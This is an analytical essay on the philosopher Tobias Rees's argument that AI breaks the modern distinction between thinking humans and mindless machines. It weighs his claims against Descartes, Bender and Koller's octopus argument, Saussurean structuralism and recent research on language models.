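# Tobias Rees on AI as a Philosophical Rupture

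## The modern concept of the human and what Rees means by a philosophical event

Tobias Rees, a philosopher and anthropologist, argues that artificial intelligence breaks a basic distinction of modern thought, between humans, who think, and machines, which do not. He calls AI a "philosophical event". On his account, Europeans began in the 1630s to understand themselves as the only things in the world with reason and language, and a machine that talks does not fit that understanding. His history of the modern idea of the human could be right even if his claim about what AI does to that idea is wrong, and vice versa.

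### Career and writings

Rees has degrees in philosophy, anthropology and neurobiology, according to his Quartz author page, *Tobias Rees*. He worked at the University of Zurich and at McGill University in Montreal, where he held the William Dawson Chair in the Faculty of Medicine. He then became founding director of Transformations of the Human (ToftH), a programme at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. The programme began in 2018, and in 2020 the Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human Program (ToftH) Receives Recognition* described it as "in its second year". Rees still directed it in June 2021, but by spring 2022 he had left and was running ToftH as a separate organisation. GESDA's *Tobias Rees* calls that organisation's school "short lived but insightful".

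After that he founded limn, a studio for philosophy, art and technology. In 2023 he became a senior fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. He has also been a visiting fellow at Google, from 2024 if The Org's directory entry *Tobias Rees* is right.

His main statements on AI, with his post at the time, are these:

- 2019, Berggruen: an essay in Quartz on why technology companies need philosophers.
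- June 2021, Berggruen: *Planetary Politics From Inside The Prison-House Of Language*, an interview in the Institute's magazine, Noema.
- Spring 2022, ToftH: *Non-Human Words*, an essay in the journal Daedalus on the text-generating system GPT-3.
- 2023, ToftH: *Tobias Rees on AI's Potential to Explore New Types of Intelligence*, for the Rockefeller Foundation.
- 2024, limn: Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a question-and-answer piece.
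- February 2025, limn and Google: *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a second Noema interview.
- October and November 2025, limn: lectures at the University of Freiburg, *Artificial Intelligence and the 2500-year-old project called Europe*, and in Singapore, in NTU's *SHAPE x STEM Talk Series* (2025).

### Concepts with a beginning

Rees works by asking three questions, which he set out for Schmidt Sciences. Which concepts do people live by without noticing? What is the history of each concept, going back to before it existed? Is anything in the present so new that the inherited concept no longer fits it?

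Rees applies this procedure to the idea that humans live in national societies, which most people take for granted. He traces the idea from Montesquieu and the French Revolution to the sociologist Émile Durkheim in the 1890s, and finds in it the assumption that humans have reason and can negotiate laws, while animals and machines only obey the laws of nature. He then asks whether the concept of society still describes a world in which microbes and machines help determine how people live together.

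The historical step proves less than Rees sometimes thinks. If a concept has a beginning, people can evidently live without it, but it may still be true. People breathed oxygen long before the 1770s, when the concept was introduced. So the argument depends on the third question, where the philosophical event becomes relevant.

In 2023, Rees defined a philosophical event as one that "creates new realities that we cannot understand or navigate with our old concepts". The failure of the old concepts is essential, and a new technology need not cause it. Rees gives the example of a violin, which is a piece of wood and strings until a virtuoso plays it. Its value comes from the player, and the familiar concepts of human user and inert tool fully describe it. He thinks these concepts don't fit AI because it has agency of its own, which neither its builders nor its users fully account for.

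Most scientific discoveries leave existing concepts unchanged. When astronomers found Neptune in 1846, they added a planet to the solar system without changing the concept of a planet. A discovery can set off a philosophical event, as Rees thinks research on gut bacteria has, but the event is the resulting change in concepts.

It is hard to tell whether a concept has failed or only needs revision. The platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, made zoologists redefine mammals without ending an epoch. Rees offers no threshold and relies on comparison instead. In 2022 he put the change that GPT-3 provokes on the same scale as two earlier ones. The first was the work of René Descartes and Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. The second came around 1900, when the philosopher Ernst Cassirer shifted the defining trait of humans from knowing the world to giving it meaning. Rees's argument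 therefore depends heavily on whether that history is accurate.

### More than nature, other than machines

In 2021 Rees summarized the modern concept of the human as the idea that humans are more than mere nature and other than machines. This also defines nature as whatever is neither human nor artificial, and technology as whatever is neither human nor natural. Since each of the three concepts depends on the other two, Rees expects a change in what counts as a machine to change the concepts of the human and nature as well.

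Aristotle already held that only humans have reason, as Rees knows. In a June 2020 essay, *From The Anthropocene To The Microbiocene*, Rees argues that Hobbes gave reason a different role. For Aristotle, reason gave humans their place within nature, as rational animals among other animals. For Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), it took them out of nature, because by reasoning they leave a state in which they live like beasts and invent a political order that nature does not contain. Rees dates this use of reason to the seventeenth century, when it became a border with freedom and knowledge on one side and mechanism on the other. He calls the view that humans differ from everything else in kind, and not only in degree, human exceptionalism.

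Rees lists intelligence, telling true from false, consciousness, language and understanding among the parts of reason. Language had a special role because other people can observe it, and Rees describes it as Descartes's "proxy for reason".

### Microbes before machines

Rees did not come to this question through AI. Around 2015, McGill University's *Tobias Rees, Ph.D* already described his subject as the way categories of knowledge change, whether because of "humans, microbes, snails, the weather, or other events". He has said he began reading about the history of the concept of the human about ten years before the 2021 interview.

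In the June 2020 essay, Rees calls the COVID-19 pandemic a great "un-differentiation", an undoing of the line between humans and nature, which he finds on three levels. First, the virus may have passed from bats through pangolins to humans, which was possible only because their cells are so alike. Second, about 8 per cent of the human genome comes from viruses, and much of that is older than the species. Third, the human body depends on bacteria, and viruses keep the numbers of those bacteria in check, much as they do in a pond. Rees thinks modern politics treated the virus as a threat from "out there" because it had inherited Hobbes's picture of nature. He says he is not arguing against shelter-in-place rules or science.

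The 2021 interview extends the challenge to every distinction in the formula. Gut bacteria blur the line between humans and nature, deep learning (the training of layered neural networks on data) blurs the line between humans and machines, and cochlear implants and synthetic biology blur the line between nature and technology. Some of the biology is questionable. Rees says that gut bacteria produce most neurotransmitters, and therefore a person's state of mind. Gut bacteria do influence the nervous system, but the brain makes its own serotonin and dopamine, and very little serotonin from the gut enters it.

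Even with better biology, the argument would have a gap. These facts count against the idea that humans are independent of nature, but they do little to show that humans aren't unique within it. A creature could owe its genome to viruses and its digestion to bacteria and still be the only one that reasons, and Hobbes could have accepted everything about the pond. A talking machine is a more serious problem for the modern concept of the human, because it isn't human but has the ability that was supposed to set humans apart.

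### Descartes's test

Descartes published the *Discourse on the Method* anonymously in 1637 (Rees's essay gives 1630). Rees quotes the remarks in Part V about magpies and parrots, which can pronounce words without showing that they think what they are saying. He does not quote the passage just before them, which bears more directly on AI.

There Descartes imagines machines that look like human bodies and copy human actions as closely as possible, and gives two ways to tell them from humans. The first is language. A machine could utter words that fit what is done to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place, or crying that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But it could never arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever anyone says in its presence, which even the dullest human can do. The second is action. A machine might do some things better than any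 person, but it would fail at others, because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each act, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation.

Descartes's argument rests on something like an engineering estimate. He pictures a machine as a stock of fixed responses and thinks it practically impossible for any machine to hold enough of them. This is a prediction that could turn out wrong, rather than a claim that a reasoning machine is a contradiction in terms.

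Machines now pass Descartes's language test. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, responds to the meaning of what people say on almost any subject, rather than choosing from a stock of fixed responses. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an early test in which people had to tell GPT-3's answers from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ordinary participants did little better than chance, and experts did worse than the researchers had expected. That test is easier for a machine than the open conversation Descartes had in mind, but people now hold open conversations with chatbots every day.

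Descartes inferred reason from language. Anyone who keeps that inference must conclude that a fluent machine has reason, which ends human exceptionalism as Descartes held it. One can instead reject the inference and say that fluent language only looked like proof of reason while humans were the only fluent speakers. Exceptionalism then loses its best public evidence but could be true, since humans may still be alone in understanding what they say, or in being conscious.

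Dropping the inference from speech to reason weakens the distinction between humans and animals, even if the distinction between humans and machines remains. Descartes concluded that animals have no reason at all partly because he thought talking takes very little reason. If it takes none, a dog's inability to talk is much weaker evidence that the dog lacks reason.

Rees needs the machine to have reason, or something close to it, but in 2022 he did not really argue that it does. In "Non-Human Words" he reasons that because machines have words, the idea that only humans have "language and logos" collapses. Yet the essay also treats language as a system to which the speaker is incidental, and if that is right, speech is poor evidence of what goes on inside the speaker. Elsewhere Rees simply asserts that the machine has it. In the 2021 interview he says machines can "clearly" have some form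 of intelligence, and by 2025 he calls AI intelligent without qualification. One can also give up human exceptionalism without relying on what chatbots have. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) considers the possibility that human achievement has no special ingredient and built up gradually and socially.

### Was the concept stable for 400 years?

In 2022 Rees called the modern structure of experience "relatively stable" over four centuries. By 2025 Rees described an epoch "stable for almost 400 years", without the qualifier. The period was less stable than either phrase suggests.

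Rees names Hobbes beside Descartes as a founder of the concept, though Hobbes gives little support to the idea that humans are "other than machines". He did hold that speech and science set humans above the beasts, which fits "more than nature". But in *Leviathan* he also defines reasoning as reckoning, the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names, and he opens the book by comparing the heart to a spring and the joints to wheels, and by asking why automata should not have an artificial life.

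A century later the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected both halves. *Man a Machine* (1747) argues that humans are more complicated machines than apes, and suggests that a teacher of the deaf might train an ape to use language. Charles Darwin, one of the most widely read scientists of his age, denied human exceptionalism in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree and not of kind.

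Rees's own dates also vary. *Philosopher Tobias Rees Raises a Question Everyone Thinks is Already Settled*, a Metro Silicon Valley lecture preview from his Berggruen years, reports that he places the origin of the concept in the Enlightenment. The abstract of his 2025 lecture at Freiburg treats the human, nature and technology as parts of a 2,500-year European project with "many minor and major ruptures". These accounts can be reconciled, since a long tradition may contain a shorter epoch, but the different dates make the boundaries look like choices.

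Doug Belshaw makes roughly this complaint in *Philosophically discontinuous times?*, a blog post about the 2025 interview. He thinks that people who divide history arbitrarily into epochs usually don't know what they are talking about. He finds Rees grand and vague, and advises readers to "follow the money", pointing to the Google fellowship. The fellowship is a reason to check Rees's argument but not to think it false, and Rees was working on changing categories well before he had any post at Google. Belshaw's warning about epochs is fair, but he offers no counterexamples, which Hobbes, La Mettrie and Darwin provide.

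Rees could reasonably reply, though he does not make this argument against these authors himself, that dissenters such as La Mettrie still argued inside the opposition between human and machine. La Mettrie classed humans as machines without changing what "machine" meant, which was still clockwork. Rees's account of early AI fits this pattern. In the 2025 interview he says that its engineers tried to explain humans in the vocabulary of machines, while philosophers such as John Searle insisted that humans were more than that. Both camps had a settled idea of what a machine was. On this reading, people kept asking the same question even when they disagreed about the answer, and an LLM is new because it does not fit what either camp meant by "machine".

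The reply saves part of Rees's thesis but narrows it, and it does not fit Darwin well, since he was not arguing about machines. Rees can no longer say that modern people understood themselves as the only reasoning things in a world of mechanism, only that they argued about it in terms that have now become too narrow. La Mettrie's side could challenge even that, because a materialist of 1747 who was shown a machine that converses would have had the concepts to describe it and would have said that he had been right.

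## Language without a human speaker: the argument of "Non-Human Words"

A materialist like La Mettrie could say that a talking machine calls for no new concepts. In "Non-Human Words", his Daedalus essay of spring 2022, Rees argues that it does, because it changes what language is. His example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020. The essay ranges widely, but its argument comes down to five steps:

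1. The modern concept of the human rests on the belief that only humans have words.
2. Critics who deny that GPT-3 really has words assume that language is a matter of meaning, and that only humans can make meaning.
3. That concept of language is little more than a century old and came out of particular historical changes, so it is not a timeless truth.
4. GPT-3 puts a different concept into practice, in which language is a system with its own internal logic and it doesn't matter who speaks.
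5. So machines have words, and the modern concept of the human fails.

Step 1 is true of Descartes, whatever happened in the centuries after him. The other steps need more work.

### What Bender and Koller argued

Rees treats the linguist Emily Bender as the most articulate of the critics, and he relies on *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses, but this too must connect words with things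 that aren't words. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on form alone receives only the expressions and cannot work out the intents, however much text it is given.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual objects.

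As a prediction about performance, this has not held up well. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus that kept giving sensible answers would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. Descartes made much the same estimate about machines, and both were wrong because a model can generalize. When Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas a current chatbot gives usable advice. Their conceptual claim could still be true, since a system might answer well without connecting "coconut" to coconuts. They likewise accept that accurate translation may not require understanding. But then good answers no longer count as evidence either way, although the bear problem was meant to use the octopus's answers to show that it lacked understanding.

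Rees makes a different objection. He says Bender thinks that non-humans have "a priori no way to learn meaning". The phrase comes from the abstract of the 2020 paper, where its subject is "a system trained only on form". The claim is about training data, and it applies to humans too. Bender and Koller say that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, and they cite Dutch children who watched German television and did not learn German. The octopus in their thought experiment is cleverer than most people and gets lonely, but it fails because it has never seen a coconut. They also say that a machine could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or interaction, and that language models may become part of a system that really understands.

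So the charge of human exceptionalism does not hold against this paper. Rees has slightly more support from another paper he quotes, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together linguistic forms by probability, with no reference to meaning. The phrase is dismissive, and people now apply it to systems very unlike those of 2021. But it too describes a kind of program, not non-humans in general. Bender does think language involves meaning, as step 2 requires. Rees adds the step's other claim, that only humans can make meaning.

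### Three conceptions of language

Rees answers the critics with a history. Rees distinguishes three earlier conceptions of language:

- **Words and being.** For Plato, Aristotle and most medieval authors, a divine reason, or logos, ordered the world, and humans had a spark of it. They could therefore learn how reality is arranged by studying the structure of language and thought.
- **Words and things.** From around 1300 the nominalists, who suspected that words were human conventions, began to pull words and things apart. Hobbes and Descartes then made language a tool for representing the world, with which people name things and organize what they know about them.
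- **Words and meaning.** Kant had held that the mind can experience the world only through certain fixed categories. After 1900 Cassirer replied that these categories are symbols, which humans invent. Language became the means by which people give meaning to a world that has none of its own. Rees connects this to the growth of individualism and city life, when people began to fill diaries and letters with their inner experiences.

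Rees makes two slips that could mislead a reader. He puts Peter Abelard in the early fourteenth century with William of Ockham, but Abelard died in 1142. He also swaps Saussure's French terms. The signifier is the *signifiant*, and the signified is the *signifié*.

The dating of the third conception is a bigger problem. Bender and Koller need only the idea that speakers use words to convey something other than words, and this idea is much older than Cassirer. Rees himself quotes Hobbes saying that a name spoken aloud is a sign to others of what the speaker was thinking, and Descartes saying that even the dullest people can put words together to convey their thoughts. On Rees's account, Cassirer added the much larger claim that humans supply all the meaning there is, but the octopus argument doesn't depend on that claim.

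Even if the dates were right, they would not refute the critics, because a recent concept can be correct, as the concept of oxygen is. Rees's alternative is no older, since Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* came out in 1916. History could weaken the critics' position if it showed that they hold it for reasons unconnected with its truth, for example because city life had led linguists to tie language to meaning. But Bender and Koller offer evidence for the position, including the children in front of the television, and Rees would have to answer it.

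The history shows that careful people have thought about language in quite different ways, so nobody can settle the question of GPT-3 just by declaring what the word "language" means. This helps Rees, but he still needs to argue for his own concept.

### Saussure and the next word

Saussure distinguished *parole*, the act of speaking, from *langue*, the system of signs that the speakers of a language share. People are born into a langue, and it limits what they can say. Each sign gets its value from its differences from the others. Saussure's example is the French *mouton*, which refers to both the animal and its meat. English has a separate word for the meat, *mutton*, so *sheep* and *mouton* differ in value even when they refer to the same animal.

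GPT-3 splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a long list of numbers. Its layers adjust each list based on the preceding tokens. GPT-3 then uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, it predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm changes the network's internal numbers whenever the prediction is inaccurate. Nobody gives it a dictionary or a grammar. Rees therefore calls it "a structural analysis of and a structuralist production of language". Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, had already found a structuralist picture of language behind word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words.

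A small example with invented counts shows how relations alone can yield structure. Suppose someone counts how often three words occur near *drink*, *cup* and *road*:

| | drink | cup | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coffee | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| gravel | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine of the angle between two rows is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have no context in common. For tea and coffee it is (8×7 + 6×7) / (√100 × √98), or about 0.99, and for tea and gravel it is 0. The calculation groups tea with coffee without using any information about drinks or stones.

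Real embeddings behave in a way that fits Saussure's view of language. As the philosopher Pete Wolfendale explains in *Computation and its Connotations*, two networks trained on the same text from different random starting numbers tend to end up with the same relative values, and the absolute values don't matter.

If we replace the three words with X, Y and Z, and the contexts with P, Q and R, the cosines stay the same, but nothing in the table shows that X is something people drink. A bigger table would let us rule out more guesses about what X means, but it would still only relate words to words.

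Large models contain patterns that match the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar internal states in models trained on text. Williams doesn't think this match is enough for the models to represent colours, because they might be using only the patterns in how people write about colours, which happen to mirror the colours themselves. For Williams, a model represents colours only if it uses the match and its success at some task depends on how good the match is.

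### Does GPT-3 confirm structuralism?

Soon after the essay appeared, Bill Benzon, who had written a working paper on GPT-3, raised two doubts in a postscript to *Is GPT-3 a structuralist?* (2022). He could not see in what sense GPT-3 is an analysis of language, or of anything. He also thought it had achieved only "a partial separation" from human agents.

The first doubt is fair, because an analysis normally helps people see how something works, and 175 billion numbers don't do that by themselves. Rees could borrow a defence from the linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that an analysis of language is valid if one can use it to produce language. GPT-3 passes that test. But Mańczak opposed Saussure. He thought language was everything people say and write, and that it is shaped mainly by how often they use its elements. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, takes the success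 of LLMs as a large-scale confirmation of Mańczak. If the same success can support both Saussure and one of his sharpest critics, Rees is wrong to say that AI companies have "experimentally established" his concept of language.

Benzon's other doubt is about where the system comes from. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, point out that for Saussure langue emerges from parole and keeps changing with it. They compare langue to a glove shaped by the movements of the hand it now guides. English needs speakers, though no particular one. GPT-3 learned from what people wrote, and people supply its prompts and make sense of its answers.

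This doesn't stop a machine from having words, because children also get their words from other people. But it does count against Rees's claim that language is a "freestanding" system. GPT-3 shows that a non-human can produce a sentence, not that language is independent of humans.

### Language without intelligence

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, also returns to structuralism in his book *Language Machines* (2025), but draws a different conclusion. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says that LLMs have captured language "along its most essential axis" but not intelligence, which he isn't sure is a coherent idea. LLMs show that a system of signs can generate new text with no intention behind it. Reference to the world is then one function of language rather than its foundation. In his review, Matthew Kirschenbaum (2025) notes that the book's examples are all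 English or German, which is a narrow base for a general theory of language.

Rees extends his argument from language to reason, which Weatherby does not do. A structuralist has good grounds for stopping at language, because if the speaker is incidental to language, speech is poor evidence that the speaker can reason.

Weatherby also declines to ask what is left for humans. He uses "remainder humanism" to describe the habit of saying that machines can do something but people do it better or more truly, and he finds it in both Bender and people who worry about superintelligence. Rees would share the complaint about Bender. But Rees wants to replace the old concept of the human with a new one, whereas Weatherby wants to study language and computation without being motivated by the human–machine divide.

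Weatherby probably separates the two too sharply. Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, reports Weatherby's view that LLMs cannot have goals, any more than the English language can. That would follow if an LLM were only a model of English. But companies also train LLMs to carry out tasks, and a theory of signs cannot explain what that training adds.

### The linguists' objection

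Some linguists think LLMs don't have language. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, describe human language as a computational system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. Speech and writing flatten those structures into strings of words, and LLMs calculate probabilities over the strings. Children learn a language from very little input, while LLMs need vast amounts. Bolhuis and colleagues also say that LLMs, unlike people, cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones, whose rules depend on the order of words and ignore the phrases they form.

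This is a much better target for Rees than Bender and Koller. It treats language as a faculty of the human mind that an LLM "in its current probabilistic form" can never have, and it rejects the idea that language does not depend on who speaks.

The argument from strings is weak, however. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings, just as people learn from sounds and represent more than sounds. Researchers have found hierarchical structure inside language models by reading their internal states and by changing those states to see how the output changes.

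The evidence on impossible languages is less clear. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they co-wrote, in which every impossible variant of English was harder for models to learn than English itself. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the hardest variant was randomly shuffled words, which is not a language, and cite later work in which models did as well on reversed English as on normal English. But in one experiment people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian, so the test may not separate humans from machines anyway.

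Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the popular version of the parrot charge, that models only reuse superficial patterns in text. They described the rules of invented languages to several models in plain English, without sample sentences, and chose rules for which familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. In all three families of tasks, the models moved towards the answers the rules required, and sometimes matched a translation key exactly. This is good evidence against the popular charge, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. It does not address Bender and Koller's claim about reference, because one can follow a rule about words without knowing what the words stand for.

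### Beyond text

By 2026 the leading models no longer fit the description "trained only on form". They learn from images as well as text, use tools, and receive feedback on their answers. Bender and Koller allowed for this. In one of their thought experiments, a model learns from English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many of the dogs in a photograph are jumping. They called the test ridiculous because nothing in the model's training linked words with pictures. Models trained on words and pictures together now routinely answer such questions.

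Feedback from human raters makes a subtler difference. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people would write but gets the question wrong. Training on text rewards that prediction, but raters who know the facts can reward the true answer instead. This is a reason to say that the model's task is about Poland and not only about sentences that mention Poland.

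The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars offers a way to combine this with what is right in structuralism. *Computation and its Connotations* explains his view that the most important part of meaning lies in inferences from sentence to sentence. A blind biologist, for example, may be unable to recognize a tiger but has to know that a tiger is an animal. Speakers also need ways into language, such as looking out of the window and saying that it's raining, and ways out, such as hearing that it's raining and picking up an umbrella. GPT-3 took in only text and produced only text. A model with a camera and control of a computer has some of these other ways in and out.

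All this supports Rees's conclusion but weakens his argument for it. A machine that can match words to pictures and act on a request has a better claim to have words than GPT-3 did. But part of its ability comes from contact with things outside language, as Bender and Koller said it must, and part comes from human raters' preferences, so it is a worse example of a self-contained system in which speakers are incidental.

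### A theme with variations

Rees wants the new concept to cover much more than chatbots. He suggests that once language no longer needs a human subject, it becomes a general theme, and human language is one variation on it. His other variations include the clicks of sperm whales, the speech of Alex (a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied), the signals that pass between trees and fungal networks, and quorum sensing, in which bacteria use chemical signals to detect how many of them are nearby. He stresses that these are not all the same. The list appeals to him because it cuts across humans, nature and technology, so the old three-way division no longer sorts anything.

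Saussure's langue is a system of signs that speakers can combine, but Rees redefines language as "a communication system" to include bacteria. This is a much weaker condition, since a bacterium that reacts to the concentration of a molecule isn't combining signs. If communication is enough, animals had language long before GPT-3, and Descartes could have agreed about the facts. In the passage Rees quotes, Descartes grants that animals show their passions through natural movements and denies only that this is speech.

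If language requires a combinatorial system, whales might have language but bacteria don't. GPT-3 qualifies because it learned the human system, so it is more a new user of the human variation than a variation of its own. That could change. According to the 2026 paper *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, it is often a stretch to call the traces that models produce on the way to an answer "natural language". If models come to work in a notation that people did not give them and cannot easily read, Rees will have a much better example than GPT-3.

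## Between human and machine: Rees's account of AI since 2023

In "Non-Human Words", Rees argued from what GPT-3 produces. Since 2023 he has argued mainly from the way AI systems learn their abilities, which lets him include systems that don't use language, such as chess programs. He sets out the view most fully in the February 2025 Noema interview with the magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels, where he calls AI's position "in-betweenness".

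For Rees, a thing is in between if it has some qualities that modern thought reserved for humans or living things and some that it assigned to machines, and neither category fully accounts for it. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, he says AI shares learning, communication and agency with living things. Yet AI is a technical system and isn't alive. He thinks it lies outside both categories, rather than halfway along a scale from machine to human or on its way to becoming human.

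### Rules and learning

According to Rees, engineers from the 1950s to the early 2000s stored knowledge in computers as symbols and added rules for deriving answers. These systems failed whenever no rule covered the situation, and one could trace everything they did back to their engineers. Rees calls these systems closed. With deep learning, engineers choose the design, the data and a measure of success, but don't write rules for answering particular questions. The system finds patterns in the data and applies them to cases nobody foresaw.

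Rees is right about where the abilities come from, but machine learning is nearly as old as AI. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described how a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who programmed it. Rees also says that deep learning systems are no longer deterministic, but in the ordinary sense they are. Given the same input and the same random choices, a trained network produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. But nobody can predict that output just by reading the program.

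### Is AI just a new kind of machine?

Rees argues that AI has some qualities of both humans and machines and is therefore neither. But a thing can belong to two categories, as a seaplane is both a boat of sorts and an aircraft, so his argument needs a definition of "machine" that rules out learning. He takes one from the modern tradition, in which machines are lifeless, closed, determined and without intelligence. AI doesn't fit that definition, but the definition may be wrong. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and when physicists split the atom, they stopped treating atoms as indivisible but still called them atoms. One could likewise say that AI is a machine that learns, and that people were wrong to think machines couldn't.

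Not everyone thought so. Chris Danta's talk *Dear AI Reader* (2026), for the American Society for Cybernetics, is about how Samuel Butler, George Eliot and Philip K. Dick wrote about machines as living, evolving things.

Rees can reply that people used to be able to infer from the word "machine" that a thing did what someone had designed it to do, and that an engineer could in principle explain each thing it did. These inferences are unreliable for AI, whatever we call it. And if "machine" no longer implies "mindless", people can't use it to say what humans are not. I think this is the best version of his claim, but it shows only that an old category has become less useful, not that AI fits no category we have.

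The abstract for *Neither Human nor Machine*, a Berggruen Institute talk Rees gave in Beijing, describes AI systems as "neither human minds nor mere tools". This wording is more careful than the title because it leaves room for a machine that is more than a tool. The philosopher Zhan Yiwen was the commentator, but there seems to be no public record of Zhan's reply.

### Intelligence and agency

Rees says that deep learning has brought a new concept of intelligence, made up of learning and reasoning. Learning is discovering the abstract principles that organize data or experience, and reasoning is applying those principles to new situations while continually refining them. He thinks deep learning systems are excellent at learning but much less good at reasoning. By his definition, the AI of early 2025 had only part of intelligence, though he calls it intelligent without reservation.

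Rees also uses the word "intelligence" loosely. In 2023 he called AI the second "epistemic thing" in history, after humans, capable of intelligence, knowledge and language. By 2025 his list of intelligent things included bacteria, octopuses and the spiral arms of galaxies. He gives learning from experience as a baseline quality of intelligence, but a spiral arm doesn't learn from experience. If spiral arms count anyway, calling AI intelligent conveys very little about it.

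Others think the definition leaves too much out. In *AI 與人類智慧*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Andler, Huang (2026) reports Andler's view that intelligence is more than solving problems. Andler thinks people understand the situations they are in and can change them, while AI has no situations in this sense. Rees partly agrees. He says people must orient themselves by their own thinking and have their own insights, so an AI, however smart, "cannot be smart for me".

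Rees's strongest claim is that AI has "a nascent sense of truth". He argues that truths share a consistent logical structure while each error is different, so a system that finds patterns can tell them apart. But popular misconceptions are consistent too, and a true statement may fit no existing pattern. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A couple of days later, Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for a source (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). The reply was false, although it agreed with decades of mathematical writing.

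Rees uses "agency" to mean that AI systems do things on their own, based on what they have learned, in ways that can't be reduced to their builders' intentions. He concludes that agency needs neither life nor interiority, by which he means a sense of self or consciousness. According to NTU, he described AI at his Singapore talks as "never alive" but having its own agency.

The conclusion follows from the definition, which covers only where behaviour comes from. People who tied agency to life and interiority usually meant instead that an agent has ends that matter to it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, plays to win because its designers made winning the measure of success, and losing isn't bad for it. So we may need two concepts of agency. Rees might welcome that, since in 2023 he said AI had made it necessary to distinguish several kinds of understanding. But if there are two,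 AI hasn't shown that the older concept was mistaken, and that concept may still apply only to living things.

### What a model can think with

A language model gives each token a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. These numbers locate the point in latent space, much as two numbers locate a point on a map, though latent space has many more dimensions. Training arranges this space so that related items lie close together. Rees says that this geometry determines what is "thinkable" for a model. He calls it the model's a priori, Kant's term for what the mind must bring to experience before it can have any. He imagines adding such spaces to the human mind, so that people could explore ideas they could never have produced.

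Rees puts the number of dimensions at tens of thousands and, for the latest models, "perhaps millions". The first figure is about right. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 dimensions wide, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). All the layers together hold about 1.2 million numbers per token, but these are successive versions of one representation, not a single space with a million dimensions.

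The number of features, the recognizable concepts that researchers extract from a model, is better described as "millions." In 2024 Anthropic used a dictionary of about 34 million possible features to study one of its models. A network can have many more features than dimensions because each feature is a direction, and a high-dimensional space can hold vast numbers of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

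Rees thinks AI's "far greater dimensional scope" makes its latent space different in kind from the brain's. But he compares a network's dimensions with the three that people can picture, not with the number of neurons in the brain. The human cerebral cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. If each counts as a dimension, as each artificial neuron in a layer does, the brain has far more dimensions than GPT-3. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't show that AI represents the world differently from people, though it may well do so.

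Rees also says that humans can't observe this space from the outside, but anyone with a copy of the model can print out every number in it. Working out what the numbers mean is harder, but researchers have made some progress. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) recorded the network's internal numbers for positions from human games. They fitted simple formulas to predict from those numbers whether, for example, a player still had both bishops. If a formula works on new positions, the network holds that information in an accessible form. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove AlphaZero uses the information to choose its moves.

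The comparison with Kant is also loose, because Kant's categories come before all experience, while a model gets its latent space from data. The latent space also doesn't determine everything a model can work out. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt helps language models solve reasoning problems. A model that writes down intermediate results can reach answers it would otherwise miss, much as people can multiply larger numbers on paper than in their heads.

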